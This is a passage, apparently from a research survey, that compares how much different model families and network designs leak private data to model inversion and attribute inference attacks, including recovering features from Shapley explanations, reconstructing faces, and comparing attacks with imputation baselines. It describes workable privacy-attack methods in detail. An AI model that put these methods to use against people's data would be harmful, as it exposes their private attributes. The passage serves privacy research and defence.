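Random guessing is a weak baseline. Always guessing the midpoint, 0.5, would give an error of 0.16 to 0.18, depending on which of the paper's two kinds of random guess the table uses. The complete attack therefore improved on a constant guess by about a quarter to a third, rather than by half. Without the known features, the generator did no better than the midpoint, so most of the gain seems to come from links between the features. An attacker with data on similar people could learn some of these links without the target model.

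Luo and colleagues report that this attack reconstructed features more accurately from networks than from logistic regressions or forests. They give two reasons. A network's boundaries between classes are more complicated, so fewer hidden values fit a given score. It also has more parameters, which may capture more of the relationships between features.

However, the researchers attacked the forest indirectly, through a network trained to imitate it. Any difference between the network and the forest adds to the attack's error, which makes the forest look safer than it would against an attack designed for trees.

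How much logistic regression leaks also depends on the attack. It leaked less than a neural network under the generative regression network attack, but equation solving recovers every hidden feature exactly if the model has enough classes. Single decision trees can't be ranked with these models because the researchers measured their leakage by the share of correct branches instead of the error in each feature.

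### Recovering features from explanations

In both studies, the attacker relied mainly on the scores. An explanation gives the attacker a separate number for each feature, which can make the hidden values easier to work out.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) attacked Shapley values, a common kind of explanation, in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*. A Shapley value measures how much a feature moved the score, compared with a reference record. To compute it, the service switches features one at a time from their reference values to the person's values and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

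An invented loan model gives the reference applicant a score of 0.40. Changing only the income to Ana's value raises the score to 0.60, changing only the deposits raises it to 0.50, and changing both raises it to 0.80. Income adds 0.20 if it is changed first and 0.30 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Deposits add 0.10 if they are changed first and 0.20 if they are changed second, so their Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between Ana's score and the reference applicant's.

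For a record with $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\frac{f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of the other features, and $x_S$ is the reference record with the values of the features in $S$ replaced by the person's values. The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so services usually estimate the result from a sample.

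The attacker in this study has somebody else's explanation but not the record behind it. A customer might have posted the explanation online, or a company might have shared it with a contractor. Oksuz and colleagues call this secondary disclosure and point out that limiting queries does not address its main cause, the exposure of the explanation.

An attacker with auxiliary data submits those records to the service, collects their explanations and trains a network to turn explanations back into records. An attacker without such data can proceed one feature at a time:

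1. Submit random records and collect their Shapley values.
2. For each feature, find random records whose Shapley value is close to the victim's.
3. If their values for that feature lie within 0.4 of one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, use the average as the guess. Otherwise, leave the feature blank.

The researchers trained neural networks, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (SVMs) on six real data sets. The SVMs transform the features non-linearly and then fit a linear boundary, so they don't belong to any of the three main families. The researchers deployed their models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and ran IBM's explanation software on their own computer. They attacked records outside the training data.

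With only 100 queries, the attack with auxiliary data reconstructed features with an average error of about 0.10. The attack with random records gave an estimate for roughly 30% of the features or more, with an average error of 0.14. The table shows the percentage of features for which the second attack gave an estimate, using 1,600 queries in the first four rows and 1,000 in the others:

| Data and service | Network | SVM | Forest | Boosted trees |
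|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, Google | 80 | 96 | 59 | 75 |
| Diabetes, Google | 83 | 70 | 45 | 54 |
| Truck faults, Google | >99 | 96 | 49 | 38 |
| Insurance, Google | 97 | 75 | 45 | 34 |
| Bank marketing, Google | 98 | 65 | 49 | 60 |
| Bank marketing, Microsoft | 93 | 46 | 42 | 34 |
| Bank marketing, IBM | 88 | 47 | 41 | 34 |

The paper calls these percentages success rates, but they count every estimate the attack gave, accurate or not. An estimate means only that the matching random records were similar to one another.

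Luo, Jiang and Xiao rank neural networks as the most exposed, followed by SVMs, random forests and boosted trees. The gap between neural networks and tree ensembles is wide on most of the data sets and appears on all three services. The rest of the order is less certain, because the attack estimated more features for the SVM trained on the credit-card data than for the neural network, and the order of the two tree ensembles varies.

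Some of the figures for tree ensembles are also unreliable. Two tables in the paper appear to report the same runs, but some of their figures differ by one digit. For boosted trees on the credit-card data, one table gives 74.9% and the other 44.9%. For forests on the diabetes data, the figures are 44.7% and 54.7%. In each case, the choice of figure determines whether forests or boosted trees rank higher.

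Trees probably resist this attack because their output changes in steps. If a forest only checks whether someone is over 30 and whether they are over 50, every age from 31 to 50 produces the same Shapley value. A network responds to age more smoothly, so similar explanations tend to come from people of similar ages.

This account differs from the one for the generative regression network, where Luo and colleagues attributed the larger leak to a network's complicated boundaries. Here, they attribute it to boundaries smoother than those of tree ensembles. Both accounts could be true, since one attack uses scores and the other uses explanations, but neither supports a general rule that simpler or more complex models are safer.

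A feature's influence on the model also affects how much the attack reveals about it. In the credit-card network, the attack with auxiliary data had an average error of 0.06 for a feature whose correlation with the output was 0.87, and 0.28 for one whose correlation was 0.06. Differences in leakage between model families could therefore come partly from which features each model relies on.

### Why linear models can leak even more

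The ranking by Luo, Jiang and Xiao includes no linear model. In *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, Toma and Kikuchi extended the attack to linear regression and found that linear models with Shapley values were more exposed than the others.

The formula shows why. In a linear model, switching a feature to the person's value has the same effect whatever the other features are. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $x_i^0$ is its reference value, then

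$$s_i = w_i(x_i-x_i^0) \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i = x_i^0+\frac{s_i}{w_i}$$

If the weight is 0.7, the reference value is 0.2 and the Shapley value is 0.56, the person's feature value must be 0.2 + 0.56/0.7 = 1.0. Sampling feature orders adds no error, because every order gives the same result.

The attacker doesn't need to know the weight or the reference value beforehand. They can submit two records that differ in every feature, and each feature's two Shapley values then define a straight line. The attacker finds the victim's Shapley value on that line and reads off the victim's value for that feature. These two queries recover every feature, as long as no weight is zero and the service doesn't round the Shapley values or change the reference record.

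The two studies are therefore compatible. Luo, Jiang and Xiao found that networks leak when the relationship between a feature and its Shapley value is close to a straight line. In linear regression, the relationship is exactly a straight line. Logistic regression falls in between if the service computes Shapley values for probabilities, because converting the sum into a probability makes the effect of one feature depend on the others. If the service computes them for log-odds, recovery is exact, as in linear regression.

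A different explanation method could change this ranking. LIME, which Toma and Kikuchi compared with Shapley values, fits a simple linear model to predictions around the person's record and reports its weights. In the simplest version, a linear target model would give everyone the same weights, so they would reveal the model but nothing about the person.

LIME explanations of networks also seem harder to invert with this attack than Shapley values. On a network trained on census data, Luo, Jiang and Xiao measured an average error of 0.077 from Shapley values and 0.188 from LIME. Guessing at random from the real distribution of the features gave 0.193. But they designed the attack for Shapley values, so one designed for LIME might do better.

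None of these figures measures how much the explanation added to what the prediction already revealed. Oksuz and colleagues argue for comparing each attacker with the same attacker without the explanation, keeping everything else unchanged. The gap between families might be smaller or larger on that measure, because the families' scores also reveal different amounts.

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* classes linear models and small trees as interpretable by design, meaning that people can understand them without a separate explanation method. An organisation may therefore publish the whole model to be transparent, which also gives attackers the weights for equation solving or the branches for path restriction.

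### A 2025 comparison without a baseline

Vijayan, Gururajan and Chan (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Defense Mechanisms Against Model Inversion Attacks*, offer a more recent comparison. They trained trees, forests and neural networks on three data sets before adding any defences. The attacker trains another network to predict the hidden attribute from the target model's outputs. The table shows how often its guesses were right:

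| Data | Tree | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 76% (race) | 86% (race) | 87% (race) |
| Steak survey | 74% (infidelity) | 85% (infidelity) | 75% (infidelity) |
| General Social Survey | 72% (X-rated films) | 78% (divorce) | 87% (infidelity) |

The last row cannot be used to rank the families because each model has a different hidden attribute. In the steak survey, the network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over repeated runs, so the gap between the network and the forest could easily be due to chance. The census row has much smaller standard deviations, but it still doesn't show how much any model leaked.

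Vijayan and colleagues don't report how often an attacker would be right without the model. In the original steak survey, always answering "no" to the infidelity question is right 83% of the time, which would beat the results for the tree and the network and nearly match the forest's. But they added artificial records to balance uneven data. If the test data were balanced too, guessing would be right only half the time, and all three models could have leaked a great deal. The paper's description of the data also lists different hidden attributes: income, religion and the purpose of a transaction. The paper therefore adds little support for any ranking.

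### Comparisons limited by the attack

Some attacks work only on certain model families. A thesis from Chalmers University of Technology adapted a GAN-based attack to tables of clinical data. The attack worked on a neural network but failed on tree-based models because it could not obtain gradients from them. Tree-based models could still leak patients' data to attacks that don't need gradients. The DRAFT attack, for example, rebuilds a forest's training data from the counts at its leaves, but it can't be used on neural networks because they have no such counts.

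Attacks on images produce yet another ranking. In the 2015 experiments on faces, attacks on softmax regression, which is linear before its final step, produced much sharper pictures than attacks on networks with hidden layers. Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther also found differences among neural networks when they tested GAMIN, their attack that starts without any real images. Convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, resisted it better than the other designs. But both attacks were weak against deep networks, and GAN-based attacks have since recovered recognisable faces from such networks. Resistance to an early attack is therefore weak evidence that the whole family is resistant.

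### Separating the family from everything else

Several other differences between the models could produce an apparent difference between families.

The network that barely leaked on the marriage survey was no more accurate than always giving the same answer. On the census data, the tree and the network were about equally accurate and leaked about the same amount. These are only two data sets, but they suggest that researchers should compare models that have learned the task equally well.

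Overfitting may explain the large leak from the decision tree trained on the steak data, because the attacker targeted people in that training data. It explains much less about the rankings in the two studies led by Luo, where the attacks targeted new records that the models could not have memorised.

The Shapley study used forests of 100 trees with up to five levels each, and boosted trees with up to three levels. Deeper trees divide each feature into smaller steps, which could bring a forest's explanations closer to a smooth curve and make them easier to invert, but the study did not vary the depth. Its results apply only to shallow ensembles and fairly small networks.

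The type of data limits which model families researchers can compare. Tree models appear in the tests on tabular data, while the face experiments use neural networks or softmax regression. Higher attack accuracy on faces than on patient records therefore doesn't show that networks leak more than trees.

The ranking of model families by how much they leak can reverse when the attacker's access changes. A client who sees only scores may learn little from a forest, while someone who downloads the forest with its leaf counts may be able to rebuild the training data.

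Finally, attacks differ in how well they suit each family. Running one attack on every model keeps the method constant, but may favour the family it was designed for. Running the best known attack on each model shows more about the real risk, although the results then depend on how much effort researchers have put into each family. The table therefore lists what attackers have recovered from each family, without ranking them:

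| Family | What the attacker can recover | Attack | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | A hidden attribute, if it affects the output enough | Exhaustive search | Labels or scores, plus the person's other details |
| Linear | Hidden features of a new record, exactly if there are enough classes | Equation solving | Weights, the record's scores and its other features |
| Linear | Features behind an explanation, exactly for linear regression | Solving for each feature | The person's Shapley values and two queries |
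| Linear | A deleted training record, approximately | Comparing two versions | Weights before and after, plus public data |
| Linear (softmax) | A recognisable face for a name | Gradient search | The model or its scores |
| Single tree | A range for a hidden feature of a new record | Path restriction | The tree, the predicted class and the other features |
| Single tree | A hidden answer given by someone in the training data | Search using leaf counts | The tree with its counts, plus the person's other details |
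| Forest | Most or all of a small training set | DRAFT | Every tree with its class counts |
| Forest or boosted trees | Some features behind an explanation | Matching random records | The person's Shapley values and queries with explanations |
| Boosted trees | Approximate values from training records | TimberStrike | Trees, leaf totals and training settings |
| Neural network | Approximate hidden features of many new records | Generative regression network | The model, many records' scores and their other features |
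| Neural network | Most features behind an explanation | Matching random records | The person's Shapley values and queries with explanations |
| Neural network | A realistic face for a name, though not always a good likeness | GAN-based search | The model, its scores or its labels, plus public photographs |

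## Does a neural network's design change how easily it is inverted?

Ordinary neural networks of similar accuracy leak similar amounts of information to a strong attack, but an unusual architecture or training method can change the amount greatly. Some of these changes leave less information in the network for an attacker to recover. Others only disrupt the gradients that one kind of attack follows, so a better-tuned attack, or one that needs no gradients, still succeeds.

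Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, ran PPA, the attack that searches a ready-made face generator, on eight networks trained on FaceScrub. All eight recognised 94–95% of test photographs, yet attack accuracy ranged from 75% to 91%, with ResNet-152 at 87% and DenseNet-169 at 77%. Smith and colleagues found the opposite order with the same attack, with ResNet-152 at 82% and DenseNet-169 at 89%. After they retuned the attack, it reached 97% on ResNet-152 and 98% on DenseNet-169, and on CelebA it reached 70% and 67%. A gap between two ordinary designs can therefore come from the attack's settings.

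A difference in accuracy can also make one design look easier to invert than another. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, the RLB-MI attack recovered 91% of identities from a ResNet-50 iris classifier but only 20% from a Swin transformer, a network that learns which patches of an image to compare. However, ResNet-50 recognised 95% of test images and the transformer only 69%, so the test can't show whether transformers are safer.

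### Skip connections

A deep network passes a picture through many blocks of layers. A skip connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the output. If $z_i$ is the input to block $i$ and $g_i$ is what the block computes, then

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + g_i(z_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i+1}}\left(1 + \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

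where $L$ is the attacker's loss. The 1 comes from the skip connection and keeps the gradient from fading as it travels back through the network. Suppose the derivative of $g_i$ is 0.1 in each of ten blocks. Without skip connections, the gradient shrinks to a ten-billionth of its size. With them, it grows 2.6-fold. Designers introduced skip connections to make deep networks easier to train, and Koh and colleagues suspected that they help attackers for the same reason.

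The researchers removed the skip connections from one stage of a network at a time and retrained it with the same settings. Removing them from the last of the four stages generally weakened the attack most. ResNets add a block's input to its output, while DenseNets attach it as extra channels:

| Network | Recognition accuracy, with → without | PPA attack accuracy, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.6% → 92.9% | 83% → 68% |
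| ResNet-101 | 94.9% → 92.4% | 83% → 59% |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.9% → 87.7% | 75% → 21% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.3% → 72.1% | 77% → 7% |

The paper's tables disagree about some other networks. For ResNet-34, attack accuracy falls from 91% to either 81% or 72%.

Less accurate networks usually leak less, so lower accuracy, rather than gradients, may explain part of these drops. Koh and colleagues therefore also compared versions saved during training that had similar recognition accuracy. The attack still did 10–15 percentage points worse on ResNets without the last skip connections, and 30–35 points worse on DenseNets without them. However, the compared versions differ in how long they were trained, because the ordinary network reaches the same accuracy sooner.

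In vision transformers, removing skip connections from the later stages ruined recognition, so the researchers removed them only from the first stage. In one of these networks, MaxViT, this reduced attack accuracy by about 30 points with little loss of recognition accuracy.

Against the altered ResNet-101, PPA still found faces that the target classified with confidence close to 1, but more of them showed the wrong person. A test with RepVGG helps explain why. This method converts a trained network with skip connections into a plain chain of layers without changing any of its outputs. After conversion, attack accuracy stayed at 81% for one such network and changed by less than one percentage point for the two others in the main test. The gradient for the input depends only on the function that the network computes, so rewiring a trained network this way offers no protection. Skip connections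 must therefore affect the attack by changing what the network learns during training.

Smith and colleagues retested this design with their retuned attack. On FaceScrub, attack accuracy against the altered ResNet-152 rose from 47% to 63%. This is well below the 97% against the ordinary network, but the altered network was also worse at recognising faces, with an accuracy of 88.6% against 94.3%. On CelebA, the altered network recognised only 54% of test photographs, so the attack's 7% accuracy there is weak evidence that the design gives protection.

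The results also depend on the evaluation model. When Smith and colleagues used an adversarially trained model to score the original attack's FaceScrub pictures, the model accepted 47% of those from the altered network and 46% of those from the ordinary one. With the retuned attack, the figures were 58% and 76%. Both studies used only attacks that follow the target's gradients, so they can't show how much information the altered networks would leak to an attacker who relies on queries.

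### Storing numbers at lower precision

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes up less space and runs faster. Networks normally use 32 bits per number. An 8-bit version takes a quarter of the space but allows only 256 values. Each number $v$ becomes

$$\hat v = s \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{v}{s}\right)\right)$$

where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values and "clip" cuts off anything outside the allowed range. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.537 becomes 0.5.

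Quantization rounds a network's values, which turns smooth changes into steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in a decision tree. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* tested PLG-MI, a white-box attack, on two 8-bit palmprint classifiers. For a vision transformer, the gradient was exactly zero at all 20 updates of the attack's generator. For ResNet-50, the software returned no gradient at all because it could not differentiate the integer operations.

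Both obstacles concern how the attacker calculates the gradient. Someone with the model file could probably get around them by converting the weights back to ordinary decimals and treating rounding as a straight line. The study used similar substitute gradients to tune its quantised networks, but didn't test them in an attack.

It also estimated how much the palmprint classifier's predictions reveal about which image someone submitted. The measure, mutual information, can be at most $\ln 50 = 3.91$ for 50 people. The full-precision network scored 3.77, and the estimate hardly changed at 8 or 6 bits. It fell to 3.25 with 4-bit weights, and to 2.66 when the numbers passing between layers also had 4 bits. Moderate quantisation therefore blocked the gradient search without removing much information from the outputs.

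Attacks that rely on queries confirm this. The table gives the share of 50 people recovered from ResNet-50 palmprint classifiers, so each person counts for two percentage points:

| Bits per number | Recognition accuracy | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.0% | 54% | 20% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 | 98.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 32% | 20% |

Recognition accuracy is almost constant in the first three rows. At 8 bits, the attack that uses scores recovered seven fewer people and the one that uses labels recovered five more, so there is no consistent benefit. (These 8-bit networks simulated the rounding in ordinary decimals, whereas the networks in the gradient test used real integer arithmetic.)

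At 4 bits, a network can resist attack only because it no longer recognises images well. RLB-MI's success on iris images fell from 91% to 34%, but recognition accuracy also fell from 95% to 21%. When the researchers adjusted the rounding to bring recognition back to 93%, the attack recovered 87% of identities. On palmprints, by contrast, an adjusted 4-bit network recognised 96.6% of test images, and RLB-MI recovered 13 of the 50 people instead of 27. That is a sizeable reduction with little loss of accuracy, but the sample is small, and a method that protects palmprints may give irises little protection.

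### Training fewer layers on private data

Most face classifiers in these experiments start from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in public images. Every layer is then usually adjusted using the private photographs. TL-DMI, a 2024 method, freezes the early layers and adjusts only the later ones, so fewer parameters can encode private information.

Smith and colleagues compared networks with and without frozen layers:

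| Network and data | Recognition accuracy, all layers → later layers only | Original PPA | Retuned PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 94.3% → 89.1% | 82% → 15% | 97% → 46% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 84.5% → 81.4% | 46% → 28% | 70% → 51% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | 94.7% → 92.1% | 89% → 29% | 98% → 67% |
| DenseNet-169, CelebA | 85.6% → 78.8% | 50% → 15% | 67% → 38% |

Retuning the attack roughly tripled its success against the first frozen network, which means that much of the network's apparent protection came from a poorly tuned search. A gap of 18–51 points in attack success remained, which is consistent with the frozen networks containing less information that an attacker can recover. But recognition accuracy also fell by 3–7 points, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

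The number of trainable layers may not be the real cause. Changing each pixel of FaceScrub photographs by at most 0.0005, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the frozen ResNet-152's accuracy from 89% to zero, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. Torp and colleagues had already argued that defences of this kind work by making networks rely on patterns that people can't see.

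### Softening or sharpening the labels

In ordinary training, the label for a photograph is 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Label smoothing moves part of the 1 to the other classes, which discourages overconfidence and often improves accuracy. For $C$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the new label is

$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With three people and $\alpha = 0.3$, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With $\alpha = -0.3$, it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises any confidence in the wrong people.

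Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that positive smoothing made networks easier to invert and negative smoothing made them much harder. These are their results for PPA on ResNet-152:

| Labels | FaceScrub: recognition | Attack | CelebA: recognition | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Smoothed ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
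| Negatively smoothed ($\alpha = -0.05$) | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Recognition accuracy changed along with the labels. The researchers also trained networks on different numbers of photographs, which makes it possible to pair networks with similar accuracy:

| FaceScrub network | Photographs per person | Recognition | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Smoothed | 20 | 93.2% | 87.3% |
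| Ordinary | 30 | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| Negatively smoothed | 50 | 88.3% | 18.9% |

The smoothed network leaked no more than an ordinary one of about the same accuracy, so much of the extra leakage from smoothing may come from higher accuracy. This comparison is rough because the networks in each pair were trained on different amounts of data. However, lower accuracy can't explain the effect of negative smoothing.

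That effect came mainly from disruption of the attack's search. Struppek and colleagues started the attack from the same latent codes on both kinds of network. Without PPA's final selection step, it reached 83% on the ordinary network and 17% on the negatively smoothed one, where the gradient kept changing direction from one step to the next. An experiment with points on a plane suggests why. A negatively smoothed network was highly confident almost everywhere, so the search met its confidence target after 53 steps, while still far from any training example. On a smoothed network, the search took 3,113 steps but ended close to a training example.

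The label-only attack BREP-MI worked about equally well however the researchers smoothed the training labels. Negative smoothing therefore left the model's boundaries between people usable to an attacker, even though it disrupted the model's scores. The network's design also mattered. On CelebA, negative smoothing reduced the attack's success rate against DenseNet-121 only from 76% to 73%.

Struppek and colleagues tried several changes to improve the attack, including a larger step size and a different loss, but did not combine those two. The retuned attack by Smith and colleagues combined them, using a loss that includes negative smoothing. Attack accuracy on FaceScrub rose from 11% to 69% for ResNet-152 and from 21% to 84% for DenseNet-169. Maps of the original attack's gradients already showed eyes, noses and mouths, so the network had been exposing facial features that the original attack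 did not use.

The challenge was less successful on CelebA, where the retuned attack against ResNet-152 gained only two percentage points and reached 36%, compared with 70% for the ordinary network. Either negative smoothing removed something useful there, or nobody has yet found the right settings.

### Resistance to adversarial inputs

Networks that resist adversarial inputs (pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes) tend to be easier to invert. A tiny change can erase a pattern too faint for people to see, but not a visible feature such as the shape of an eye. A resistant network therefore relies more on visible features, and its gradients point towards changes that a face generator can produce.

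Torp and colleagues found that recognition accuracy and robustness together predicted leakage for three defences with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Their formula scored only 0.32 on networks trained in other ways. Smith and colleagues suspected that weak attacks were hiding the pattern. They refitted the formula on 16 networks and used it to predict the leakage of 32 others. It scored 0.60 with the original attack and evaluation model, and 0.74 with the retuned attack and an adversarially trained evaluation model. The typical error in the second case was 16 percentage points. The formula includes recognition accuracy, so it adjusts for differences in accuracy between networks.

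The table shows some of the ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. The third column gives recognition accuracy after adversarial changes of at most 0.0005 per pixel, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The last two columns give the highest attack accuracy across the original and retuned attacks:

| Training | Recognition | After tiny changes | Attack, standard evaluator | Attack, adversarially trained evaluator |
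|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 85% | 97% | 76% |
| Mild adversarial training | 92.8% | 92% | 84% | 97% |
| Strong adversarial training | 89.1% | 88% | 63% | 96% |
| Early layers frozen | 89.1% | 0% | 46% | 34% |
| Hidden triggers | 92.6% | 0% | 87% | 66% |
| Deliberately fragile | 94.1% | 0% | 6% | 4% |

The last row provides the clearest evidence. Torp and colleagues designed this training method to make a network as sensitive as possible to tiny changes while still recognising unaltered photographs. The resulting network was almost exactly as accurate as the ordinary one, yet it leaked very little under either evaluation model, and retuning the attack didn't help. The network must still contain information that distinguishes people, but apparently in patterns that a face generator can't draw. Nobody in this study attacked it with queries alone, so a failed gradient search could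 also explain the low leakage.

The network with frozen layers and the one with strong adversarial training both recognised 89.1% of test photographs, but the adversarially trained network leaked more, by 17 points under the standard evaluation model and 62 under the other.

But fragility doesn't guarantee privacy. The network with hidden triggers learned to associate each person with a secret pattern meant to mislead attackers. It was as fragile in this test as the network with frozen layers, but the retuned attack reached 87% against it.

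The evidence that robust networks leak more than ordinary ones is also weaker than the evidence that fragile ones leak less. Mild adversarial training reduces leakage when measured with the standard evaluation model, but increases it when measured with the adversarially trained evaluation model, which may be biased towards adversarially trained networks. When a separate face-recognition network was used to measure the distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs, the lowest average distance was 0.76 for the mildly adversarially trained network and 0.71 for the ordinary one, so by this measure the ordinary network leaked slightly more.

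## Does the model leak its training data or only general patterns?

If a model has learned that smoking predicts lung disease, anyone can use it to infer that a smoker is more likely to have the disease, even if that smoker's records were never in the training data. An attacker can also reverse the inference and guess that someone with lung disease smokes. On one view, neither inference is a leak, because the link is a fact about the world that any good study would find.

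Jayaraman and Evans cite a 2016 blog post in which the computer scientist Frank McSherry argues that statistical inference is just "science" and does not threaten privacy. The warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues is open to this objection. The effect of the VKORC1 gene on the dose is biological, and the attack was only three percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so a patient who had refused to take part would have been almost as exposed.

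Jayaraman and Evans reply that someone harmed by a correct guess doesn't care whether it came from their own record or from a general pattern. If the pattern was not public, releasing the model made the guess possible. The source does matter for the remedy, because withholding a record can protect someone from a model that memorises it, but not from a model that reveals a general pattern.

### Two ways to measure the leak

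Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100 people to predict lung disease, which half of them have. Of these people, 40 of the 50 who are ill and 15 of the 50 who are healthy smoke. The attacker knows who is ill and wants to know who smokes. Filling in "smokes" raises the model's score for lung disease, so the attack guesses that every ill person smokes and every healthy person doesn't. It is right for 75 people, made up of the 40 ill smokers and the 35 healthy nonsmokers.

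The attack guesses correctly for 75 people, 20 percentage points better than guessing "smokes" for everyone, which would be right for 55. An attacker with a public survey linking lung disease to smoking would make the same 75 correct guesses without the model, so the attack adds nothing over this imputation baseline.

| Guesses based on | People in the training data | Other people |
|---|---|---|
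| The most common answer | 55% | 55% |
| A public survey | 75% | 75% |
| A model that learned the same link | 75% | 75% |
| A model that also memorised records | 95% | 75% |

Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, compare rows: they define leakage as the gap between an attacker's success with the model and without it. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, compare columns instead. Their attribute advantage is

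$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{target in training data}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{target from the population}]$$

The memorising model has an attribute advantage of 20 percentage points. The ordinary model has none, even if the attacker has no survey and learns about the link only from the model.

Yeom and colleagues considered comparing the attacker with someone who guesses without the model, but decided against it because it would count patterns that already exist in the population as leaks from the model. The result of that comparison also depends on what the person without the model knows. In Wu and colleagues' version of the warfarin attack, that person doesn't know the patient's dose either, so the gap between the two includes whatever the dose alone reveals.

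An attacker who already knew every pattern in the population could learn nothing new from a model about people outside its training data. Any gain over imputation would then have to come from memorised records. Real attackers know much less, so the size of the leak measured in an experiment depends on how much data the researchers give the attacker.

### How often attacks beat imputation

Jayaraman and Evans trained two neural networks, each on 50,000 records from a different data set. One network predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a Texas hospital patient had, and the other predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $90,000. Their imputation baseline was a separate network that predicted the hidden attribute from auxiliary data alone.

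CSMIA, the attack based on confidence scores, did worse than always guessing the most common value in three of four tests. On race in the census data, it was right for 6% of people, compared with 78% for the constant guess. The strongest black-box attack multiplies the confidence score by the conditional prior. It beat imputation by one or two percentage points in three tests and by five on gender in the census data, where it scored 64%. Even those five points may not come from the model, because the attacker knows each person's income class and the formula for the imputation baseline leaves it out.

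The researchers then set a task closer to what a real attacker might want. From 10,000 people in the training data, the attacker names the 100 most likely to be Hispanic (in the Texas data) or Asian (in the census data). Random choices would be right 28% and 6% of the time. In the table, a decision tree combines each attack's output with the imputation:

| Auxiliary records | Texas: imputation | With black-box attack | With white-box attack | Census: imputation | With black-box attack | With white-box attack |
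|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 73% |

On its own, the black-box attack did no better than chance. Jayaraman and Evans count an attack as better than imputation if its average precision minus one standard deviation exceeds imputation's average precision plus one standard deviation. By that rule, black-box attacks beat imputation in 8 of 54 comparisons and white-box attacks in 30. White-box attacks beat it in 27 of the 36 comparisons where the attacker had 50 or 500 records, but in only 3 of the 18 where the attacker had 5,000.

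In the white-box attack, the attacker takes people whose ethnicity they know, enters "Hispanic" for all of them, and records how strongly each neuron responds. They keep the ten neurons that best separate the people who really are Hispanic from the rest, and use a weighted average of their responses to score everyone else. Since the ethnicity field is the same for everybody, the differences must come from the other fields. The network has apparently learned useful combinations of those fields from its 50,000 training records, and the attacker uses them to infer ethnicity.

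The white-box advantage may be partly due to a weak baseline. Imputation on the census data was worse with 500 records than with 50, and on the Texas data it was worse than chance with 50. Neural networks often learn badly from so few examples, and a simpler imputation method might have narrowed the gap.

The white-box attack also found Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. With 5,000 auxiliary records, an average of 76 Texas patients had a low imputation score but a very high white-box score. Of these, 39 (51%) were Hispanic, compared with 28% in the data as a whole. An attacker who labeled everyone in this group Hispanic would still be wrong about half the time.

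The researchers deleted these 39 patients' records and retrained the network to find out whether it had memorised them. On average, 23 of the 39 remained exposed, and 11 others became exposed. Most of the leak therefore didn't depend on the patients' own records. It is harder to say why the other 16 were no longer exposed, because some scores would have changed even if the network had been retrained on the same data, and the researchers didn't make that comparison.

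Kabir and colleagues object that imputation is a fair baseline only if the auxiliary data resemble the training data. They resampled the same two data sets to make 19 training sets from each, with weaker or stronger correlations between the hidden attribute and the outcome. CSMIA and LOMIA, its label-only counterpart, generally became more accurate as the correlation grew. Imputation didn't, because its auxiliary data kept the original correlation. The test shows that a model can reveal patterns peculiar to its training data, even without memorising individual records. It doesn't show how often real attackers' auxiliary data differ from the training data in this way, because the researchers created the difference deliberately.

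### Influence of the hidden attribute

Researchers have given three explanations for why some models leak more than others: the hidden attribute's influence, overfitting and predictive power.

Wu and colleagues study influence in models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. The influence of a field is the probability that switching it changes the output when the other fields are random. If switching the hidden field changes the output for 60% of people, an attacker who knows the output and all the other fields learns the hidden answer with certainty for those 60% and has to guess for the rest. If both answers are equally common, the attack is right 80% of the time.

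This works only if the attacker's information is reliable. For example, a model might return "yes" whenever a record of 20 yes-or-no answers contains an odd number of "yes" answers. Switching any answer always changes the output, so every answer has the greatest possible influence. But if the attacker has a 5% chance of being wrong about each of the other 19 answers, they guess the hidden answer correctly only 57% of the time. Wu and colleagues call this sudden loss of accuracy "invertibility interference".

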